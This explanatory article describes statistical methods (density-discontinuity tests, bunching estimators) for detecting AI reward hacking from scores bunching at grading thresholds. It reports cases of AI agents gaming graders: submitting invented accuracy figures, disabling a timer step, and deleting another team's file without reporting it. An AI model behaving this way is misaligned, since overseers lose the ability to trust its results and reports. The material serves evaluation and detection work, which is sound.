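# Detecting reward hacking from scores that bunch just past a grading threshold

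## Why might reward hacking show in the distribution of scores?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a test or reward function in a way its designers did not intend. The term comes from machine learning, where developers train and evaluate AI systems by scoring many of their outputs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes most of these scores as proxies. Passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) stands in for working code, and user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. Where the proxy differs from the real aim, a system can score well without achieving that aim.

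Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define specification gaming as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation function. They note that others call this reward hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, treats specification gaming as the broader term and keeps "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism itself. The two terms are interchangeable for the statistics of scores.

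Suppose a health insurer takes a little off a customer's premium for every day their phone counts at least 10,000 steps. The step counter is the grader, which scores the behaviour. The count is the score, and 10,000 is the threshold, or cutoff, the value at which the reward changes. A customer who has reached 9,600 by bedtime can shake the phone until it counts 10,000. This is reward hacking, because it earns the discount without the exercise the insurer wanted. Over thousands of customers, the shaking would change the density of the step counts, meaning how thickly the counts lie at each value (like a histogram smoothed into a curve). There would be more days just over 10,000, and fewer just under, than if nobody shook their phone.

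Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built an AI case with the same parts. A model has to record its confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but the valid ones fall short of its quota. The emails it reads also contain sales it should not log, such as another person's sale or one with too large a discount. The tool that adds up the sales is the grader, the running total is the score and the quota is the threshold. A model that reaches the quota must have logged something invalid. This setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming among the eight the researchers tried.

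### How common reward hacking is

The most current figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests launched at the start of December 2026. Its reward-hacking measure is the share of runs in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools) cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, gives more rates: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little.

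How often agents cheat also depends on what they know about the grader. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports preregistered experiments in which agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

Gray Swan's measure covers many kinds of cheating, some of which don't involve a score near a threshold. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The rates therefore show how common cheating is, but not how often a histogram of scores could reveal it.

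### Why a cutoff might leave a mark

Suppose an agent has to make a program at least twice as fast. The score is the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new one. A speedup of 1.99 earns nothing, while 2.00 and 3.00 both earn the full reward. The agent therefore has a reason to get from 1.99 to 2.00 but no reason to go beyond 2.00.

Suppose the agent, by whatever means, raises some results that would have fallen just short of 2.0, and stops once they pass it. The density will then have a surplus just above 2.0 and a gap just below it. Economists call this pattern bunching, and have long looked for it in tax returns, exam marks and waiting times, where people may have reason to land on one side of a line. Applying the method to AI outputs is an extrapolation from that work, and assumes that the AI system responds to the cutoff in a similar way.

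Whether scores bunch at a threshold depends heavily on how the reward is calculated. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give agents 32 working programs to speed up, most of them scientific applications. The reward for a correct program is the fraction of the original running time that it saves, so a speedup of 1.99 earns about 0.497, a speedup of 2.00 earns 0.500, and a speedup of 3.00 earns 0.667. Liu and colleagues also report how many tasks each agent made at least twice as fast, but that count doesn't affect the reward. An agent working for this reward has no special reason to stop at a speedup of 2.0, so the distribution of its speedups should be smooth around that value.

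A model could come to aim past a grading threshold in two ways. Its instructions may state the cutoff, or training may have reinforced outputs that passed, creating a habit of passing that carries over to later tasks. The evaluation organisation METR gives the second explanation for the cheating it has observed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model receives no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations, and takes the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in training.

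The agent also needs some idea of how close its score is to the threshold. Liu and colleagues let agents call a public test as often as they like during a run, and in most tasks the test reports the new running time along with either the baseline running time or the speedup. An agent with that feedback could aim for a threshold quite closely. But a separate program computes the final score using inputs the agent has not seen, often larger ones, which would make its aim less precise.

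### Recorded scores and bare verdicts

Many graders compute a number and then base a verdict on it. The number may be a speedup, the fraction of tests that a program passes, the points that a judge model awards against a rubric (a marking scheme), the word count of an answer, or a p-value, which by convention must be below 0.05 for a result to be called significant. For a p-value or a maximum length, the rewarded side is below the threshold, so the surplus of scores appears just below it and the gap just above.

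Other graders record only whether each run passed, so there is no distribution of scores to examine. Results from 2,000 runs would give a pass rate, but a run that barely passed with 2.01 would look the same as one that scored 9.0.

Thaman describes a run of this kind, in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a machine-learning model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check the submission and worked out that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file, and passed every automatic check. If a thousand runs did the same, they would all get the same passing result. Thaman caught the exploit by recomputing the results on hidden data.

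METR looked for reward hacking on RE-Bench, one of its sets of tasks, by searching the runs of OpenAI's o3 model for anomalously high scores and then reading those runs by hand. This search did not work on HCAST, another set, because many of its tasks have a binary score and no score can exceed 1, so METR had a second model read the outputs instead. The score search also missed hacks when METR compared the two methods on runs of an older Claude model. Together the methods found five, and the score search found three of them.

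METR looked at the far end of the distribution rather than at scores near the cutoff. In one of its examples, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already computed, and it disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. A hack like that would score far above a threshold of 2.0 and add nothing to the bunching just past it.

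A pass/fail verdict alone can still reveal gaming when honest work cannot pass. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models coding problems with one deliberately incorrect unit test, so any program that passed all the tests had gamed them. On an ordinary task, honest work can also pass, so the verdict alone does not distinguish it from gaming.

Whether individual scores are available often depends on what the evaluator saves. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests agents on physics simulations for graphics chips, measures a speedup for every passing submission. It then reports the share of tasks on which the agent passed and exceeded each of three cutoffs: 0.5, 0.9 and 1.05 times the speed of a reference program. Subtracting one share from another gives the share of tasks that fell between two cutoffs, such as 0.5 and 0.9, but that range is much too wide to show scores bunching just past a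 threshold. The individual speedups would show any bunching, if the evaluator saved them.

Some graders already compare a measured speedup with a cutoff. Shetty and Jain (2025) describe one in GSO, a benchmark in which models optimise real codebases. A solution passes if it preserves correctness and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Using a second model as judge, they classed 30% of solutions as reward hacks on average, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. The hack rate fell as they raised the speedup cutoff, and they conclude that most of the exploits are crude tricks that fail when the cutoff is strict. Part of the fall may be arithmetic, since they divide by all the tasks attempted and a higher cutoff lets fewer solutions of any kind through. We also can't infer from the falling rate whether the hacked solutions gathered just past the cutoff.

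### A running example

The following numbers are invented, but the set-up resembles the benchmarks above. AI agents make 2,000 attempts at a code-optimisation task. The grader times the original program and the new one, and passes the attempt if the speedup is 2.0 or more. It saves both the speedup and the verdict.

| Speedup | Verdict | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 up to, but not including, 2.0 | Fail | 60 |
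| 2.0 up to, but not including, 2.1 | Pass | 100 |
| All other values | Either | 1,840 |

The window just below the line holds 3% of the runs, and the window just above it holds 5%. Each window is 0.1 wide, so the average density per unit of speedup is 0.3 in the lower window and 0.5 in the upper one. The count could rise like this by chance, or because the density is climbing at that point anyway, and we need a test statistic to judge how likely that is.

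Programs that score just above and just below a threshold differ little in running time. If the original program takes 10 seconds, a speedup of 2.00 means a running time of 5.000 seconds and a speedup of 1.99 means about 5.025. Measured times also vary slightly from run to run. When Liu and colleagues re-ran unchanged programs on three of their tasks, the measured speedups were within 2% of 1. A 2% error at a speedup of 2.0 is 0.04, so a program whose true speedup is 1.98 could be measured above or below 2.0. *GPUPhysBench* uses a cutoff of 1.05 instead of 1 because it treats a speedup just above 1 as within timing noise.

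Even if the surplus is real, it may not all come from reward hacking. The 100 runs just past the line may include one agent that tampered with the timer until it showed 2.03, and another that rewrote a slow loop, measured 1.96, kept working, and stopped at 2.03. The second agent did what the task asked, but the two runs look the same in the histogram. The insurer has the same problem, because a customer with 9,600 steps at bedtime can also reach the target by walking round the block.

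People's results can bunch at a threshold without any cheating. *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a study of 9,789,093 marathon finishing times, found significant bunching at round numbers such as four hours. Runners produced it by planning and by adjusting their effort near the finish. According to the working-paper version, explicit rewards cannot explain the pattern, so the round numbers were enough to motivate runners.

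It can be hard to say whether a program counts as cheating even after reading it. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), another test of agents on software speed, audits extreme speedups. In the problem cases, the agent had worked out how the benchmark's validator ran the program and changed the source code to fit those conditions. *PERFOPT-Bench* counts this as exploiting a shortcut but calls the boundary "genuinely case-by-case", since tuning a program to one fixed workload can be sound engineering.

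A surplus of scores just past the threshold shows that the threshold affected the scores, provided that chance and other causes unrelated to it have been ruled out. Reward hacking could produce this surplus, but so could honest work that stops once it reaches the target.

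## How does a density-discontinuity test work?

A density-discontinuity test compares the density of scores just above a threshold with the density just below it, and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. It needs only the scores and the threshold, so an evaluator can run it on scores for an AI system's outputs as well as on data about people.

### Comparing two counts

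The simplest version compares the number of runs just below the threshold with the number just above it. In the running example, 60 runs had speedups between 1.9 and 2.0, and 100 had speedups between 2.0 and 2.1. If the density were flat around 2.0 and no agent aimed for the cutoff, each of these 160 runs would be equally likely to fall in either window, like a fair coin toss. The number in the upper window would then average 80, with a standard deviation of √(160 × ½ × ½), or about 6.3. The observed count is 20 above that average, so its z-score (the distance from the expected value in standard deviations) is 20 / 6.3, or about 3.2. A count of 100 or more would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

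The ratio of the two counts gives nearly the same answer. Its logarithm is ln(100/60), or 0.51, and would be zero if the counts were equal. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/100 + 1/60), or 0.16, and dividing the logarithm by its standard error gives about 3.1. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if this figure is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A test that follows this rule should raise a false alarm in 5% of the datasets that have no jump.

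Researchers use the same comparison, called a caliper test, to look for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They count the published results that lie just above and just below the significance threshold, within a narrow band. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) credits Gerber and Malhotra with introducing the test in 2008, and says its main advantage is that it makes few assumptions, since researchers don't have to estimate the size of the true effects in a field. The narrow band can leave very little data, though. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applied the test at several widths and had only three estimates to compare at the standard width.

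### How a slope can pass for a jump

The coin-toss comparison assumes that the density is flat across both windows. Suppose it climbs steadily, from 0.2 at a speedup of 1.9 to 0.6 at a speedup of 2.1, with no jump. The average density is 0.3 in the lower window and 0.5 in the upper one. With 2,000 runs, the expected counts are 60 and 100, as in the running example. The z-score is still 3.2, although no agent has responded to the cutoff.

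Kudrin (2023), in *Theoretical Contributions to Meta-Analysis for Research Transparency*, showed that honest research results can mislead the caliper test in this way. Published results often come with a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and count as significant if it is beyond 1.96. Suppose that every study in a field examines a real effect with an average z-statistic of 2.5. The density of results then peaks at 2.5 and is still rising at 1.96. In Kudrin's simulations of 5,000 such results, an average of 686 fell within 0.2 of the threshold. A normal curve centred on 2.5 puts about 361 of those above the threshold and 325 below. That imbalance makes a caliper test at the 5% level raise a false alarm more than a third of the time. Kudrin also proved that, for a band of any fixed width, there are honest distributions for which the false-alarm rate approaches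 100% as the sample grows.

The same problem arises when counting p-values instead of z-statistics. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021), in *Detecting p-hacking*, proved that for many common statistical tests, the density of p-values without p-hacking is continuous and never rises as p increases. Even a literature without p-hacking will therefore usually have somewhat more p-values just below 0.05 than just above it. According to Kudrin, the standard caliper test is valid for p-values only when their density is flat, which requires every effect under study to be zero.

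Kudrin calculates the largest surplus that honest results could produce, whatever the true effects, and infers p-hacking only when the observed surplus is larger. This works because z-statistics follow a normal curve around the true effect. But the distribution of honest speedups depends on the task and the agents, so no similar formula gives the largest honest surplus, and an evaluator has to estimate the distribution's slope from the scores themselves.

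### McCrary's test

McCrary (2007) proposed a density-discontinuity test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. Economists often use regression discontinuity to measure the effect of a programme by comparing people who just qualified for it with people who just missed out. The comparison can fail if people can choose their side of the qualifying threshold. In McCrary's example, a doctor randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If some patients in room B learn of the plan, they will move to room A, and the doctor could notice the problem because room A would be more crowded.

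The test begins with a histogram that has very narrow bins, placed so that no bin contains scores from both sides of the cutoff. The analyst converts the count in each bin to a density by dividing it by nb, where n is the total number of scores and b is the bin width.

Next, the analyst fits a straight line to the heights of the bins, separately on each side of the cutoff. Only bins within a certain distance of the cutoff count. This distance is the bandwidth, h. Bins closer to the cutoff get more weight, which falls steadily from 1 at the cutoff to 0 at distance h. The two lines reach the cutoff at heights f₊ (from above) and f₋ (from below), and the estimated jump is the difference between their logarithms:

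θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

Its approximate standard error is

SE = √[ (1 / nh) × (24 / 5) × (1 / f₊ + 1 / f₋) ]

Dividing θ by SE gives a figure to compare with 1.96 and −1.96, as before. Statisticians call this a Wald test.

The table below splits the two windows of the running example into bins 0.02 wide, in two invented ways. Both have 60 runs below the cutoff and 100 above it. (McCrary suggests more than ten bins per bandwidth, but five are enough to show the arithmetic.)

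| Pattern | Runs in each bin, 1.90 to 2.00 | Runs in each bin, 2.00 to 2.10 | Line from below reaches 2.0 at | Line from above reaches 2.0 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 9, 10, 12, 14, 15 | 17, 18, 20, 22, 23 | 16 | 16 |
| Jump | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 12 | 20 |

For the steady climb, both lines reach the cutoff at 16 runs per bin, which is a density of 0.4. The estimated jump is zero, so the slope no longer distorts the result. For the other pattern, the densities at the cutoff are 0.3 and 0.5, and θ is 0.51.

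Allowing for a slope makes the estimate less precise. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the standard error for the second pattern is 0.36. The estimated jump of 0.51 is only 1.4 times this, so it is not significant, although the two-count comparison gave a ratio of 3.1 for the same 160 runs. The difference comes from the factor of 24/5 in the formula. Without it, the standard error would be 0.16, as in the two-count comparison.

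A wider bandwidth includes more runs. If the bandwidth were 0.5 and the fitted lines still met the cutoff at heights of 0.3 and 0.5, the standard error would fall to 0.16 and the test statistic would rise to 3.2. But real densities are curved, so a straight line fitted over a wide range can miss the true height at the cutoff. If all the surplus runs lay between 2.00 and 2.05, a line fitted out to 2.50 would also average away much of the surplus.

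The choice of bandwidth can decide the test's result. McCrary recommends looking at the histogram and the fitted curve under several bandwidths, using an automatic rule as a guide, and reporting how far the final choice departs from that rule. The bandwidth that gives the most accurate density estimate leaves some bias in the test, and halving that bandwidth is a simple way to reduce the bias. In simulated samples of 1,000 scores with no jump, McCrary's test falsely detected one about 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

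McCrary also tried the test on two kinds of vote. In elections to the US House of Representatives, neither party can easily control its exact share of the vote, and the test showed no jump at 50%. In roll-call votes within the House, members can make deals in advance and then check how everyone voted, and the test showed strong evidence of manipulation.

### Fitting the cumulative distribution instead

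*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2019) develops a version of the test that needs no histogram. This version starts from the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of scores at or below each value. The density is the slope of this curve. In the jump pattern above, the cumulative share rises by 3 percentage points between 1.9 and 2.0 and by 5 points between 2.0 and 2.1, so the slope changes from 0.3 to 0.5 and the curve has a kink at the cutoff.

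To measure the kink, Cattaneo and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the cumulative share on each side of the cutoff, usually a quadratic, and take its slope where it reaches the cutoff. Their test statistic is the difference between the two slopes divided by its standard error:

T = (f₊ − f₋) / SE

The analyst no longer has to choose a bin width, only a bandwidth. Cattaneo and colleagues' software for the statistical programs R and Stata chooses the bandwidth from the data. The standard procedure chooses it for a quadratic curve but runs the test with a cubic one, to limit the bias that the bandwidth would otherwise cause.

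The software uses triangular weighting by default, which gives no weight to scores beyond the bandwidth, as in McCrary's test. Imai and Okamoto (2024), in *Kernel Choice Matters for Boundary Inference Using Local Polynomial Density*, found that the choice of weighting function, or kernel, makes a large difference here, contrary to the common assumption that it makes little. They recommend weights proportional to e^(−|u|), where u is the distance from the cutoff measured in bandwidths. These weights fade gradually and never reach zero, which makes the estimated slopes much less erratic.

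In one simulation, Imai and Okamoto repeatedly generated 1,000 scores with a cutoff at 0.9, then moved half of the scores between 0.7 and 0.9 to random points between 0.9 and 1.1. The test found the jump in 52% of runs with triangular weights and 95% with the fading weights. When they moved no scores, both versions raised false alarms slightly less than 5% of the time, so the higher detection rate with the fading weights was not due to a greater tendency to raise false alarms.

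More manipulation did not always make the jump easier to find. With 500 scores and triangular weights, the test found the jump in 41% of simulations when half of the scores had moved, but in only 36% when 95% had moved. When nearly every score has moved out of the region below the cutoff, very few remain for estimating the density there. With the fading weights, the test found the jump in 87% of simulations when half of the scores had moved and 99% when 95% had. An evaluator who used the default settings on a model that almost always gamed its grader could miss a gap that is obvious in the histogram.

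Imai and Okamoto also reanalysed data from a published study of groundwater rights in California. They found a large jump where the original analysis had found none.

### What the tests assume

All these tests assume that the density would be continuous at the cutoff if nobody had responded to it, meaning it could slope or curve there but not jump. An evaluator can't check this directly, because the scores that would have appeared without the cutoff are unobservable, and so has to argue for it from how the grader produces scores. The assumption is easier to defend for measured running times, because random timing noise blurs any sharp edges in the distribution of honest speedups.

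The continuity assumption fails for a score with only a few possible values, such as the number of unit tests a program passes out of 20. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) notes that continuity is hard to defend in most applications, and cites Frandsen's 2017 version of the test for discrete scores. Heaping, where scores cluster on favoured values such as round numbers, can also create a jump unrelated to the reward.

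The test also detects manipulation only if it runs mainly in one direction. McCrary gives the example of teachers who mark an exam that decides which pupils go to summer school. Summer school helps half of the pupils and harms the other half, and the teachers can tell which pupils it would help. They lower the marks of some pupils who just passed and would benefit from going, and raise the marks of an equal number who just failed and would be harmed. The numbers of pupils just above and just below the pass mark stay the same, so the test doesn't detect the manipulation.

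AI agents could also shift scores across the threshold in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel out. Suppose 20 runs that would have scored 1.97 score 2.03 because the agent tampered with the timer, while 20 that would have scored 2.03 score 1.97 because a different agent prefers to fail. The histogram would look the same as it would without either change. If more runs moved one way than the other, the test could detect only the difference.

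The standard errors assume that the scores are independent. Kudrin notes that several results from one research paper are likely to be related, and recommends a standard error that allows for such clusters. Repeated runs of one model on one task may be related in the same way. If 30 of the 100 runs just above the cutoff contain almost the same program, they provide less evidence than 30 independent runs would.

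Even when these assumptions hold, θ measures only the difference in height at a single point. Determining how many runs moved requires estimating the excess mass over a wider range of scores.

### Graders with several cutoffs

Some graders apply several cutoffs to the same score, as *GPUPhysBench* does with its three speed levels. Testing each cutoff separately raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With three independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Kudrin's alternative for p-hacking is a joint test of the 1%, 5% and 10% significance thresholds, which compares the surpluses at all three with the largest that could arise without p-hacking.

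Other graders give each output several scores and set a cutoff for each. Suppose a program passes only if its speedup is at least 2.0 and its numerical accuracy is at least 0.99. An agent gains nothing by raising the speedup of a program that fails on accuracy. Crippa (2024), in *Manipulation Test for Multidimensional RDD*, therefore applies the test of Cattaneo and colleagues to each score using only the outputs that pass all the other cutoffs, then squares the resulting test statistics and adds them up. If no score's density jumps at its cutoff, the total follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are scores.

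Suppose the test statistic is 2.0 for speedup and 2.0 for accuracy. The sum of their squares is 8.0, which exceeds 5.99, the 5% limit for two scores, so the joint test finds manipulation. With the Bonferroni correction, at least one statistic would have to exceed 2.24, and neither does. Crippa's joint test is more powerful than the Bonferroni approach when manipulation affects all the scores, but it has no clear advantage when manipulation affects only one.

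As a shortcut, economists have often replaced each case's scores with a single number, its distance from the boundary between passing and failing. Crippa shows that the test's result then depends on the units of measurement, and that jumps in opposite directions can cancel. In one simulation, some cases crossed into the passing region at one cutoff while others crossed out of it at the other. The distance test detected this no more often than its false-alarm rate of 5%.

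*Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Samiahulin, 2026) still uses distance to the boundary but prevents upward and downward jumps from cancelling out. The method uses one part of the data to estimate whether the density jumps up or down at each stretch of the boundary. It then swaps the two sides in the rest of the data wherever the estimated jump is downward, so that the jumps add together. With 1,000 simulated cases, the method found the jumps in 72% to 87% of simulations, depending on how many random splits of the data Samiahulin averaged over. It raised false alarms about 6% of the time.

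Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo (2026), in *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs*, again use the coin toss. Their test works for boundaries of almost any shape, including the boundary of a grader that passes an output if it reaches any one of several cutoffs. Their main example is the diagnosis of high blood pressure, which requires a systolic reading of at least 140 or a diastolic reading of at least 90.

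One density-discontinuity test uses a fixed number of cases closest to the boundary. If the density is continuous, it changes little over such a short distance, so each case is about equally likely to lie on either side. The test groups neighbouring cases in many different ways and finds the group with the most lopsided split, allowing for its size. It then compares that split with the most lopsided ones in thousands of simulated sets of coin tosses. Because the test looks at each part of the boundary separately, it can find jumps in opposite directions that would cancel in the total. Selecting more cases provides more data but includes cases further from the boundary, where a slope can again cause false alarms.

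## How does a bunching estimator measure how many outputs moved?

A bunching estimator compares the observed scores with an estimate of the counterfactual distribution, meaning the scores that would have appeared without a threshold. The excess mass is the surplus over that estimate on the rewarded side of the threshold, and the missing mass is the shortfall on the other side. If outputs only moved from just short of the threshold to just past it, the two masses are equal, and either one gives the number of outputs that moved.

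Economists developed the method to study taxes. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) used the number of Americans with incomes close to a tax threshold to estimate how strongly people respond to tax rates. He found clear bunching at the first threshold of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US benefit for low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. He also found bunching at the income where income tax begins, but at no other threshold.

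### Kinks and notches

The pattern in the scores depends on how the reward changes at the threshold. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the method, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the reward changes, from notches, where its level jumps. Most income taxes have kinks. If the tax rate rises from 20% to 40% at $50,000, someone who earns $50,001 pays the higher rate on only one dollar.

Pakistan's income tax had notches, because crossing a threshold raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. In *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, Waseem gives the example of a self-employed person with an income of 500,000 rupees, who owed another 12,500 rupees in tax if they earned one rupee more.

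Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined about a million Pakistani tax returns a year. At every notch they found too many self-employed people just below the threshold and too few just above it. A kink produces only a bunch if the tax rate rises at the threshold, or only a hole if the rate falls.

A pass/fail reward is a notch, since the payoff jumps from zero to the full amount at the cutoff. Unlike in Pakistan's income tax notches, the favoured side is above the cutoff, so runs move up from below, leaving a surplus above the cutoff and a gap below it.

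A grader would create a kink if its reward rose in proportion to the speedup up to 2.0 and then stayed flat. An agent that could have reached 2.5 would have a reason to stop at 2.0. The bunch would consist of runs that would otherwise have scored higher, and none of them would have received an unearned pass.

### Estimating the counterfactual

Kleven and Waseem adapted a procedure that Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, credits to Chetty and colleagues in 2011. With the directions reversed to suit a pass mark, it has these steps:

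1. Sort the scores into narrow bins, with a bin edge at the threshold, and count the scores in each bin.
2. Exclude a window around the threshold, wide enough to cover all the bins that outputs left or entered.
3. Fit a polynomial (a curve such as a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic) to the counts in the remaining bins.
4. Extend the curve across the window and read off the expected count for each bin.
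5. Add up the surplus above the threshold and the shortfall below it.
6. Adjust the edge of the window and repeat until the two totals match.
7. Estimate the margin of error by repeating the calculation on resampled data.

Kleven and Waseem carry out the third and fourth steps in a single regression:

c_j = β₀ + β₁z_j + β₂z_j² + … + β_p z_j^p + (a separate term for each bin in the window) + error

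Here c_j is the count in bin j, z_j is the score at that bin and p is the order of the polynomial. The separate terms match the counts inside the window exactly, so those bins have no influence on the curve. The counterfactual count, ĉ_j, is the value of the polynomial without the separate terms. For a pass mark, the two masses are

excess mass B = sum of (c_j − ĉ_j) over the window's bins above the threshold

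missing mass M = sum of (ĉ_j − c_j) over the window's bins below the threshold

The table below adds neighbouring bins to the running example. The last two columns give the counts that two curves predict when the excluded window runs from 1.9 to 2.1.

| Speedup | Runs | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 1.7 | 72 | 80 | 72 |
| 1.7 to 1.8 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| 1.8 to 1.9 | 87 | 80 | 87 |
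| 1.9 to 2.0 (excluded) | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| 2.0 to 2.1 (excluded) | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 2.1 to 2.2 | 87 | 80 | 87 |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 72 | 80 | 72 |

With the straight line, the expected count is 80 in each bin. The excess mass is 100 − 80 = 20 and the missing mass is 80 − 60 = 20, so an estimated 20 runs moved. That is 1% of all 2,000 runs, 20% of the 100 runs just above the threshold, and 25% of the 80 runs that would otherwise have fallen just below it. The estimator can't identify which 20 of the 100 runs moved.

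Economists often divide the excess mass by the average counterfactual count per bin and call the result b. In this example b is 20/80, or 0.25. If the bins were a fifth as wide, the expected count per bin would be 16, and b would be 1.25 for the same 20 runs. An evaluator who wants to know how common gaming is should therefore report the number of runs or a percentage. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public contracts in Colombia, reports the excess as a number of contracts and as a share of those just inside the threshold, and adds b for comparison with other studies.

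Kleven and Waseem calculate the margin of error with a bootstrap. They take the gaps between the fitted curve and the actual counts, draw from these gaps at random to create many artificial histograms, and estimate the bunching in each. The standard deviation of these estimates is the standard error. The World Bank's guide to the method, *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, notes that many bunching studies have so much data that sampling error may be small. In those studies, this bootstrap may partly capture errors from choosing the wrong polynomial. With 2,000 runs, sampling error is not small, because a count of 100 has a standard error of about 10, which is half of the estimated surplus. An evaluator would therefore do better to resample the runs instead of the gaps.

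### When the two sides don't balance

Kleven and Waseem could set the window's edge on the bunching side by eye because the bunch at a Pakistani notch was sharp. The gap on the other side was more spread out. Waseem's later version of the method starts the edge on the gap side close to the threshold and moves it outward in small steps, fitting a new curve each time, until the missing mass equals the excess mass. For a pass mark, the lower edge would move.

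This rule assumes that every output that left one side of the threshold landed on the other side, within the window. The World Bank guide calls this one-sided, bounded manipulation and describes the assumption as less restrictive than it sounds, because a tax threshold often gives people a reason to move in only one direction.

The masses may still fail to match. *Discretion at the Margin* looks for contracts with estimated values just below a threshold and widens the window above the threshold until the masses balance or the window reaches 1.25 times the threshold value. At the cutoff for small purchases, the window reached that limit before the masses balanced.

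A pass/fail grader could make the excess mass just above the threshold larger than the missing mass below it by encouraging agents to stop early. An agent that would have reached a speedup of 2.6 may stop at 2.05 because more speed earns nothing. Its run adds to the excess mass but not to the missing mass, so the missing mass would be a better guide to how many runs crossed the threshold. An agent that tampers with the timer and lifts a speedup from 1.95 to 9.0 has the opposite effect, adding to the missing mass but not to the excess mass near the threshold. An evaluator should report both masses, since forcing them to match could hide either problem.

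### Who could have moved but didn't

Kleven and Waseem also used the gap to estimate how many people failed to respond. In a range of incomes just above a notch, a taxpayer could work less and still keep more money after tax. Nobody should choose an income in this range, whatever their preferences, so those who remain must have been unaware of the notch or unable to adjust. About 90% of the wage earners in these ranges stayed there, as did 50% to 80% of the self-employed. If a is the share who stayed, dividing the excess mass by 1 − a gives the bunching that would occur if everyone knew about the notch and could adjust. That is about ten times the observed bunching for wage earners and two to five times for the self-employed.

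That correction doesn't carry over to a pass mark. Getting from 1.95 to 2.0 takes more work or tampering, so an agent that stays at 1.95 hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The 60 runs left in the lower window may come from agents that could not improve the program, did not try, or declined to cheat, and these cases look the same in the histogram.

### The identification dispute

Most of the controversy over bunching estimators concerns a different quantity, the elasticity of taxable income. This is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%. Economists need it to predict the effects of changing tax rates.

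The number of people who bunch is roughly B = h × Δ, where h is the number of people per dollar of income and Δ is the furthest distance anyone moved. A bunch of 1,000 people could mean 10 people per dollar over a range of $100, or one person per dollar over a range of $1,000. People in the second case respond much more strongly to the tax. At a kink, we can't tell from the data which case is true, because the people from that range have all moved into the bunch.

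Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved that this problem is general. If people's preferences can have any distribution, any positive elasticity is consistent with any bunch at a kink. They illustrated the proof by producing the same income distribution from elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. In their model, a bunch still shows that people respond to the tax, because an elasticity of zero would produce no bunch.

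Saez's estimator avoids the problem by assuming that the density of preferences is a straight line across the missing range. The usual defence is that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Blomquist and colleagues call this circular, since the length of the range depends on the elasticity, which the economist is trying to estimate.

Other economists have replaced the straight line with weaker assumptions that give a range of answers. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) limits how steeply the unseen density can rise or fall. For married, self-employed people facing the Earned Income Tax Credit, a conservative limit gives an elasticity of at least 0.48, whereas the straight-line method gives 0.77. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (Goff) restricts how the distribution can curve. Goff checked this restriction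 using data extracted from the graphs in 27 published papers and found that it usually held, though a substantial minority of the papers showed some violation.

The two sides also disagree about notches. Bertanha and colleagues show that the elasticity can be inferred from a notch, because the width of the empty range beside it indicates how far people were willing to move. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this inference requires assuming a specific formula for people's preferences, and that real data generally have no empty range. Kleven and Waseem's data support the second point, because many taxpayers remained in the ranges that should have been empty.

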